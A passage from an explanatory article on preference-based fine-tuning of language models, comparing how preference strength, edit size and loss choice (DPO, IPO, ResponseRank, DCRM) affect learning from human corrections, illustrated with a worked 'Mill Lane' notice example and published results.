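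They tested the idea on UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 preferences. They used its ratings, rather than human judgments, to decide which of two preferences was stronger, then discarded the ratings. They built 120,000 such comparisons in two ways. One method gave every preference an equal number of weaker partners. The other drew pairs at random, so strong preferences were ranked higher more often and had more influence.

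The table shows results for a model with 3 billion parameters. Accuracy is measured on new UltraFeedback pairs, and the correlation is between the model's gap and the difference in ratings. The last column shows how each version's responses compared with those of plain DPO, as scored by a larger reward model.

| Training method | Accuracy | Correlation with rating difference | RewardBench | Wins against plain DPO |
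|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | 75.5 | – |
| Same margin for every pair | 71.2% | 0.29 | 75.8 | 54.9% |
| Margin from ratings | 71.9% | 0.34 | 77.5 | 61.3% |
| Loss scaled by ratings | 72.1% | 0.34 | 77.1 | 53.7% |
| Comparisons, equal numbers | 80.0% | 0.24 | 76.7 | 57.8% |
| Comparisons, random pairs | 71.1% | 0.36 | 78.9 | 62.4% |

A model trained with a margin of 1 for every pair, regardless of preference strength, won 54.9% of the time. Setting the margins from the ratings, which reflect strength, raised the win rate by about six points, to 61.3%. Random comparisons did slightly better still, although they contain less information than the ratings they were based on.

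The method with the highest accuracy did not produce the best responses. Using equal numbers of examples at each preference strength improved accuracy on weak preferences but reduced it on strong ones. These results support the view in *Llama 2* that the clear cases matter most, and suggest that knowing preference strength is useful partly for deciding which errors to tolerate.

The size of the gains is uncertain. The reward model that picked the winners had also trained on UltraFeedback, and it agreed with a separate judge, GPT-4.1 mini, only 69% of the time. On AlpacaEval, random comparisons scored 14.2%, against 11.7% for plain DPO and 12.4% for margins from ratings, each with an uncertainty of around one point.

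In a more realistic version, GPT-4.1 mini decided which preference was stronger for a sample of 5,000. All the methods then scored between 73.1 and 73.8 on RewardBench, so the advantage on that benchmark disappeared. The model trained on comparisons still won 62.2% of the time against plain DPO, compared with 56.9% for the model trained with margins from ratings. With 7,500 preferences and strength again taken from the ratings, comparisons won up to 77% of the time and margins from ratings 60%. As with the offset method, strength seems to be most useful when there is little data. Random errors in the comparisons reduced the win rate, but the method still worked well when the errors were mainly between preferences of similar strength, as human errors probably would be.

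### Ranking preferences by an unreliable signal

Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, compares the strength of preferences using signals that already exist, such as how long an annotator took to choose, so nobody has to make the comparisons by hand. It keeps only the ranking of preferences from strongest to weakest within each group, such as one annotator's choices.

The model learns from these rankings through the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to lists. The list contains the gap for each preference and, in last place, a fixed value of 0. At each position, the chance that a preference comes next is e^(gap) divided by the sum of the same quantity over everything not yet placed. Suppose a group has two preferences, with gaps of 2 and 1. The probability of the correct order is

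e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49.

The probability of the reverse order, with the weaker preference first, is 0.22. Training raises the probability of the observed ranking by making every gap positive and the gaps of stronger preferences larger. If a group contains only one preference, the formula reduces to e^(gap) / (e^(gap) + 1), the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability, so preferences without a strength signal can go into the same training set.

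Kaufmann and colleagues first tested this on simulated choices, where the true gaps between options were known and each simulated annotator worked at a different speed. ResponseRank matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% as much data. Ordinary training ignored response times, yet it did better than a rival method that converted them directly into gaps, so treating a noisy signal as exact can be worse than leaving it out.

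On real data, the signal mattered a lot. The researchers used MultiPref, in which 227 crowdworkers compared pairs of chatbot responses, with each pair judged four times. The researchers ranked these preferences by three signals and tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark.

- Ranking by how many of the four annotators agreed improved the score by 3.0 points over ordinary training, and matched it with about 30% fewer pairs.
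- Ranking by the annotators' own labels, "slight" or "clear", improved it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.
- Ranking by response time worked poorly, perhaps because the annotators also had to fill in reasons and categories, which took up time unrelated to the choice.

On new MultiPref pairs, a control with random rankings beat ordinary training, so some of the benefit there came from the form of the loss. On RewardBench 2, only informative rankings helped.

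Agreement, the best of these signals, is missing from most edit logs because only one person corrects each draft. Like response time, edit size takes no extra work to collect, but it depends on the person and the task and reflects things other than preference.

### Why ranking suits edit distance

A margin computed from an edit would depend on choices unrelated to the editor's preference, such as whether to count words or characters. For the deleted sentence in the Mill Lane notice, either count would be far too large as a margin, since even a gap of 12 implies near-certainty. Someone would have to choose a rate for converting counts into margins, and the best rate for a fast typist would probably be wrong for a slow one.

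Ranking avoids these choices, because the three Mill Lane edits keep the same order in words and in characters. Ranking each editor's corrections separately also removes differences in habit without an estimate of the editor's average, since somebody who rewrites everything still has larger and smaller rewrites. A group could also be limited to drafts of similar length, because longer drafts offer more to change. If an editor has only one correction in the log, it has nothing to be ranked against and would be used as an ordinary preference. Many short edits would be tied at one word, but ResponseRank can split a group so that tied preferences don't appear in the same ranking.

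Ranking can't correct a signal that puts preferences in the wrong order, as edit size does for the lorry driver. Training on that ranking would teach the reward model to assign a larger gap to deleting the sentence about photographs than to correcting the weight limit. If this driver's log contains many such corrections, the error is systematic and would do more damage than a random order. Grouping corrections by edit type as well as by editor would at least avoid this error, because the two corrections would never appear in the same ranking.

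## Should a larger edit count for more or for less in training?

Every edit pair in the training data influences the model, even if nobody chose how much. A larger edit could count for more because it took more effort, or for less because more of its changes are probably incidental. The simplest approach ignores edit size and works reasonably well.

### The same separation for every pair

Berger and colleagues trained Tower, an open multilingual model, on corrected translations from English into German (Wikipedia articles) and Russian (text from Microsoft Office). They used IPO, a loss that demands the same separation from every pair:

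(gap − 1/(2β))²

The gap is how much training has raised the log-probability of the corrected version relative to that of the draft. Berger and colleagues set the parameter β to 0.1, which makes the required gap 5. IPO's loss rises again if the gap exceeds 5, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. They chose IPO because the corrected version is always the preferred one in an edit pair, so nothing else would stop the gap from growing.

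If the editor changed nothing, the two texts are identical and the gap is always zero. IPO therefore learns nothing from these unedited drafts, which made up more than half of the Russian training examples. The researchers kept them because supervised fine-tuning can still use them. The Russian drafts also needed lighter corrections overall, with 17 word edits per 100 words in the test data, compared with 36 for German.

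The table compares the training methods on an automatic quality score out of 100. It also shows how often, among test pairs that editors had changed, each model gave the corrected version a higher probability than the draft.

| Text or training method | German score | Russian score | Correction more probable, German | Correction more probable, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original drafts | 92.78 | 93.07 | – | – |
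| Editors' corrections | 95.55 | 95.29 | – | – |
| Tower, no training | 94.33 | 85.50 | 57.8% | 59.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 95.63 | 95.29 | 61.7% | 57.2% |
| IPO | 95.87 | 89.65 | 68.3% | 62.3% |
| Both losses together | 95.67 | 95.55 | 67.6% | 62.3% |
| Supervised, then IPO | 95.87 | 95.62 | 69.9% | 63.0% |
| Supervised, then both losses | 95.91 | 95.85 | 69.3% | 68.4% |

The best recipe was supervised fine-tuning followed by the two losses together. In Russian it beat every alternative by a statistically significant margin. In German it beat all but the version that finished with IPO alone, and its lead over supervised fine-tuning was only 0.3 points. Other automatic measures gave similar results, but no person judged the translations.

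IPO alone did badly in Russian because the untrained model often translated its instructions instead of the source text. A loss that only separates two texts can change which one is more likely while leaving both very unlikely, so the model first has to learn to produce something like the corrected version. Even the best German models gave the draft a higher probability than the correction in about 30% of the edited pairs.

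Berger and colleagues suspect that one separation for all pairs is not ideal. When two texts share a long opening, the words after it must account for the whole separation. Suppose the separation of 5 applies to the total log-probability of the Mill Lane notice. For edit A, which corrects the weight limit, nearly all of it must come from one word, so training must make "3.5" about 148 times as likely relative to "35". For edit C, which rewords the directions, nine words can contribute, so each needs to shift by a factor of only 1.7.

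The required change was far larger in the actual experiments, because Berger and colleagues average the log-probability over the tokens of each text. To move that average by 5, the probability of one word in a 40-word notice would have to change by a factor of about 10⁸⁷. In German, the average difference between correction and draft grew from 0.05 to at most 0.16, far below the target, so the loss gave every edited pair nearly equal weight. If the target were within reach, one-word edits would continue to influence training after longer edits had met it, and requiring equal separation would favour short edits.

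### Margins from size and from severity

To make larger edits count for more, one could set the margin m in the loss −log σ(gap − m) according to edit size. Suppose a reward model scores each corrected Mill Lane notice 1 higher than its draft, so the gap is 1. The table compares a margin of four times HTER with margins based on severity, which are 2 for the wrong weight limit and 0.25 for the other two edits. The pull is the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap. Without a margin, all three edits have a loss of 0.31 and a pull of 0.27.

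| Edit | Margin from size | Loss | Pull | Margin from severity | Loss | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: weight limit | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 2 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| B: deleted sentence | 1.71 | 1.11 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| C: reworded directions | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

When margins are based on edit size, deleting the sentence about photographs pulls about 2.3 times as hard as the safety fix to the weight limit, which gains almost nothing over having no margin. The deletion also keeps pulling for longer, since its pull doesn't fall to 0.27 until its gap reaches 2.71, while the weight limit's falls to 0.27 at a gap of 1.1. When margins are based on severity, the order reverses, and the weight limit pulls 2.3 times as hard as either of the other edits.

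The multiplier of four is arbitrary, but changing it doesn't help. The deletion pulls 1.3 times as hard as the weight-limit edit at one times HTER, and three times as hard at ten times HTER. Dividing by the draft's length instead of the corrected version's lowers the deletion's pull from 0.67 to 0.55 but doesn't change the order. The severity margins are also invented, and they take more work to obtain because someone has to recognise that a changed digit is dangerous.

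No published training run appears to set its margins by the size of people's corrections. The offset that Amini and colleagues add to DPO could be based on edit size, and *ResponseRank* could use the order of the sizes, but their experiments used other signals. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* analyses a loss based on edit size but does not train a model with it. Edit distance is used to build preference pairs in *Macro* (2026), a method that trains models to explain a classifier's decision by changing its input until the decision flips. A smaller distance earns a higher score there because the task calls for minimal changes, though exact copies of the input serve as rejected examples. A model writes all the texts, so the distances do not measure people's corrections.

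*Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues, 2025) gives extra weight in training to one type of edit, the replacement of one valid term with another. Business terms often have several valid translations. "Transfer" has 27 in German, the most of any term in the company's dictionary, depending on whether goods, data or a phone call is moving. The researchers collected 123,518 corrections in which an editor had made such a replacement. They then added losses that apply only to the words that make up a term, so the rest of the sentence doesn't dilute the effect of a one-word correction.

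After ordinary fine-tuning on these corrections, the model chose the editor's term 53.7% of the time. Adding a preference loss over whole sentences raised this to 54.6%. Combining whole-sentence losses with losses on the terms alone raised it to 56.3%, with no significant change in overall translation quality. The gain is modest. Every pair contained a term correction, so the experiment doesn't show how to weigh one type of edit against another.

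That experiment also showed a practical risk of requiring a large separation. IPO squares the shortfall, so its gradient grows with the distance to the target and can outweigh the supervised loss when the target is far away. The 2025 paper by Berger and colleagues therefore caps that gradient and, in its best-performing combination, multiplies the supervised loss by ten. Large margins for large edits could cause the same problem, with a few heavily rewritten texts dominating each training step.

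### When distance stands for noise

Huang and Goyal take the opposite view of size. Their score for a pair of responses, DCRM, divides the reward gap by a measure of the total difference, so a larger edit distance lowers it:

DCRM = (σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1)

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the other response, e is their edit distance in tokens, and p is the difference between their log-probabilities under the model before training.

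If we use the severity margins as reward gaps for the Mill Lane edits, count words instead of tokens, and leave out p, the weight limit edit scores 0.19, about 40 times the deletion's score and 31 times the rewording's. But the formula favours any short edit. A 12-word deletion cannot score above 0.038, even if the deleted sentence was libellous, while a one-word edit reaches that score with a reward gap of only 0.31.

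To test the measure, Huang and Goyal built several preference datasets from the same 60,000 prompts and used DPO to train three small chat models on each. In some datasets, both responses came from the same model, and a reward model picked the best and worst of five. In others, one response came from Gemma 2 9B and the other from the weaker Mistral 7B, and either the reward model picked the better one or Gemma's response always counted as better. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B, with DCRM rescaled for readability and the model's length-adjusted win rate against a version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Before DPO, the model won 12.6%.

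| Source of the pairs | Edit distance | Log-probability difference | DCRM | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2's own responses | 427 | 32 | 4.54 | 22.4% |
| Gemma's responses | 370 | 92 | 2.87 | 15.9% |
| Mistral's responses | 526 | 159 | 1.59 | 15.5% |
| One from each, reward model chooses | 542 | 226 | 1.13 | 14.1% |
| One from each, Gemma always preferred | 542 | 226 | 0.43 | 13.3% |

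The order by DCRM matches the order by win rate. Over a wider set of training runs, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with −0.51 for edit distance alone and 0.43 for the reward gap alone. On MT-Bench, its correlation with improvement was only 0.20. The datasets also differ in more than distance, and training on a model's own responses may help for other reasons, such as correcting the model's own mistakes.

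Choosing new pairs from a fixed pool of responses gives a cleaner comparison. When each pair had one response from each of two models, selecting the pair with the highest DCRM gave win rates of 16.8%, 24.5% and 26.1% for the three chat models, compared with 16.2%, 21.7% and 24.4% for selecting the pair with the largest reward gap. Taking distance into account therefore seems to help somewhat when the reward gap is known.

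Edit distance is a poor guide without the reward gap. When Huang and Goyal dropped the gap from the formula and chose the closest pairs of Llama 2's own responses, the win rate fell from 22.4% to 14.8%. Dropping edit distance instead raised the win rate to 24.0%, although scores on two other benchmarks fell. An edit log normally contains the distance but not the reward gap, so giving small edits more weight based on distance alone would resemble the version that lowered the win rate. A separate reward model could supply the gap, but to score a factual fix it would need to have learned the relevant facts.

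Huang and Goyal also asked GPT-4o mini to name the three most prominent differences between the responses in a sample of pairs. Even in the best dataset for Llama 2, only 42% of these differences were relevant to the task and favoured the preferred response. In the worst, where Gemma's response was always the preferred one, the figure was 36%, and the trained model had picked up Gemma's emojis and bold text. If an editor corrects a weight limit and also rewrites the whole notice, a model trained on that edit may likewise learn mainly the new style, because style accounts for most of the difference between the two versions.

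Their pairs still differed by hundreds of tokens after selection because they were separate responses rather than corrections. The results support avoiding needless differences between long responses, but they don't show what happens when the distance falls to one word, where training has different problems.

### How DPO can make the right answer less likely

DPO's loss falls when the preferred text becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. Suppose the model is about to write the weight limit in the Mill Lane notice. It gives the wrong limit, "35", a probability of 60%, the correct limit, "3.5", 10%, and other figures the remaining 30%. After training on edit A, it gives "35" 3%, "3.5" 5%, and other figures 92%. The probability of "35" has fallen by a factor of 20 and that of "3.5" by a factor of 2, so the gap between their log-probabilities has shifted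 by log 10, or 2.3, in favor of "3.5". With β set to 1, this lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.10, but the model now gives the correct limit half as often as before.

Razin and colleagues (2024) named this problem likelihood displacement, and Pal and colleagues (2024) proposed a repair called DPO-Positive. According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes an open Polish language model, the problem arises especially when the two responses differ little, and DPO-Positive does better than DPO mainly on pairs with small edit distances. DPO-Positive adds a penalty when the preferred text becomes less likely than it was before training. If the penalty equals the fall in log-probability, it adds 0.69 in the Mill Lane example and brings the total loss to 0.79. This is higher than the starting loss, so training would not move in that direction.

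*Rethinking DPO* (2025) traces part of the problem to the loss, which depends on the logarithms of the two texts' probabilities. A logarithm is steepest near zero, so if the preferred text is ten times as likely as the rejected one, the loss is ten times as sensitive to a change in the rejected text's probability as to an equal change in the preferred text's. As the rejected text becomes rarer, training does more to lower its probability further and less to raise that of the preferred text. When both texts become less likely, other texts must become more likely, and these may be worse than either.

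Near-identical pairs make this worse because most of the draft is correct. In edit A, 39 of the draft's 40 words also appear in the corrected notice. DPO penalises the whole draft, including the true statement that drivers should turn left at the church. The corrected notice gets credit for the same statement, but the two effects may not cancel exactly because the words follow slightly different text. *GAW-PO* (2026) addresses this by weighting each token of the rejected text separately. It reduces the penalty on tokens whose suppression would interfere with the preferred behaviour and never raises a penalty above DPO's.

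Berger and colleagues saw this effect in both directions in their translation experiments. Supervised fine-tuning on the German corrections also raised the probability of the drafts, although the model never trained on them. IPO alone lowered the probability of both. The researchers suggest that the texts are so similar that changing the probability of one moves the other's in the same direction, or that widening the gap requires moving probability to other texts. Either would explain why supervised fine-tuning followed by a preference loss worked best, since the first raises the probability of the corrections and the second holds down that of the drafts.

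### Learning to copy the draft

Supervised fine-tuning has a different weakness when the edits are light. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to edit other models' responses. One group of annotators wrote feedback on each response, and a separate group edited the response to follow that feedback. After excluding responses that most annotators considered perfect or useless, the researchers had 14,461 edited responses. The model learned to produce the edited version from the request, the original response and the feedback.

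The trained model returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the feedback pointed out clear faults. The human editors never did this. Wang and colleagues suspect the loss is responsible, because it scores every token and human edits keep most of the early ones. A model can therefore get most tokens right by copying.

The Mill Lane edits show how much light edits favour this shortcut. Suppose a model copies the draft, giving each copied word a probability of 99% and each word the editor changed or added a probability of 1%. On edit A, where one word in 40 is different, its average loss is 0.12 per word. On edit C, where nine words out of 42 are different, it is 1.0, about eight times as much. A dataset made up mostly of small factual fixes would therefore strongly reward copying, although those fixes may include the most important corrections.

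To stop the copying, Wang and colleagues built a second dataset in which a good edit was preferred to both the unchanged response and an edit in which the annotator had ignored the feedback and followed their own opinion. They trained a reward model on these preferences, then used its scores to train the editing model with reinforcement learning. The copying disappeared, but the final responses improved little. The score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, went from 86.4 to 87.0, which is within the margin of error.

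The annotators' bad edits shortened the response by 122 characters on average, while their good edits lengthened it by 33. Wang and colleagues attribute this to incentives, since deleting text is easier than writing it. This is another reason to distrust margins based on HTER, which would give a hurried deletion more influence than a careful correction of the same passage.

Another way to avoid copying is to train only on the part that changed. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) starts each example at the point where the model's text goes wrong and trains the model to produce the editor's replacement from there. For edit A, the model would see the notice as far as "vehicles of up to" and learn to continue with "3.5". The unchanged words add nothing to the loss, so the model isn't rewarded for copying them. The paper also gives a DPO version, which trains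 the model to prefer "3.5" to "35" at the same point, but leaves comparing the two methods to future work.

### Hard to learn from is not the same as weakly preferred

Preference strength depends on a person and two texts, whereas the difficulty of learning from a pair depends on the model and the loss. Changing "35" to "3.5" and changing "at" to "by" are about equally hard for DPO to learn from, because each leaves nearly the whole text unchanged. The lorry driver cares a great deal about the first change and not at all about the second. A rule that discards near-identical pairs, as Meta did when it trained Llama 3, would drop both pairs, while a rule that divides by distance would give both a large weight.

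Difficulty can also change while the preference stays the same. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a company replaces its translation system but has only corrections of the old system's drafts. The new model, GPT-OSS 120B, already translates better than the corrected drafts in most respects, although the corrections are still better in style and fluency. The translators still preferred their corrections as strongly, but the pairs had become harder to use.

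Plain DPO on 24,000 English–Hindi corrections lowered the share of translations that passed all seven automatic quality checks by 0.4 percentage points, and supervised fine-tuning raised it by only 1.8. The researchers' own loss raised it by 14.9 points, and professional translators who checked 2,000 of the translations found a gain of 13.8. This loss tends to lower the probability of both the draft and the correction, but it keeps the draft less probable than the correction and prevents the model from drifting away from its own translations. The gain disappeared without this protection against drift. Accuracy fell by 5.4 points, which the researchers attributed to oversimplified wording.

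Lowering the probability of the preferred text is therefore not always a mistake. It helped here because the model could already write something better than the correction, but it does harm in edit A, where "3.5" is exactly what the model should write. Distance from the correction is also an unreliable measure of how well training worked. Dhaipule and colleagues found that their best model's translations were further from the human corrections than the untrained model's (54 word edits per 100 words, against 52). Supervised fine-tuning produced the closest match but hardly increased the number of acceptable translations.

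A margin accounts for strength but not for difficulty, and it can make the difficulty worse. In the earlier example, DPO halves the probability of "3.5". This bad outcome lowers the loss by 0.60, so a penalty equal to the fall in log-probability (0.69) is enough to rule it out. With a severity margin of 2, the same outcome lowers the loss by 1.57, which is more than the penalty. A developer who raised the margin on edit A because the error is dangerous would have to multiply the penalty by at least 2.3 to keep the model from becoming less likely to write the right limit.
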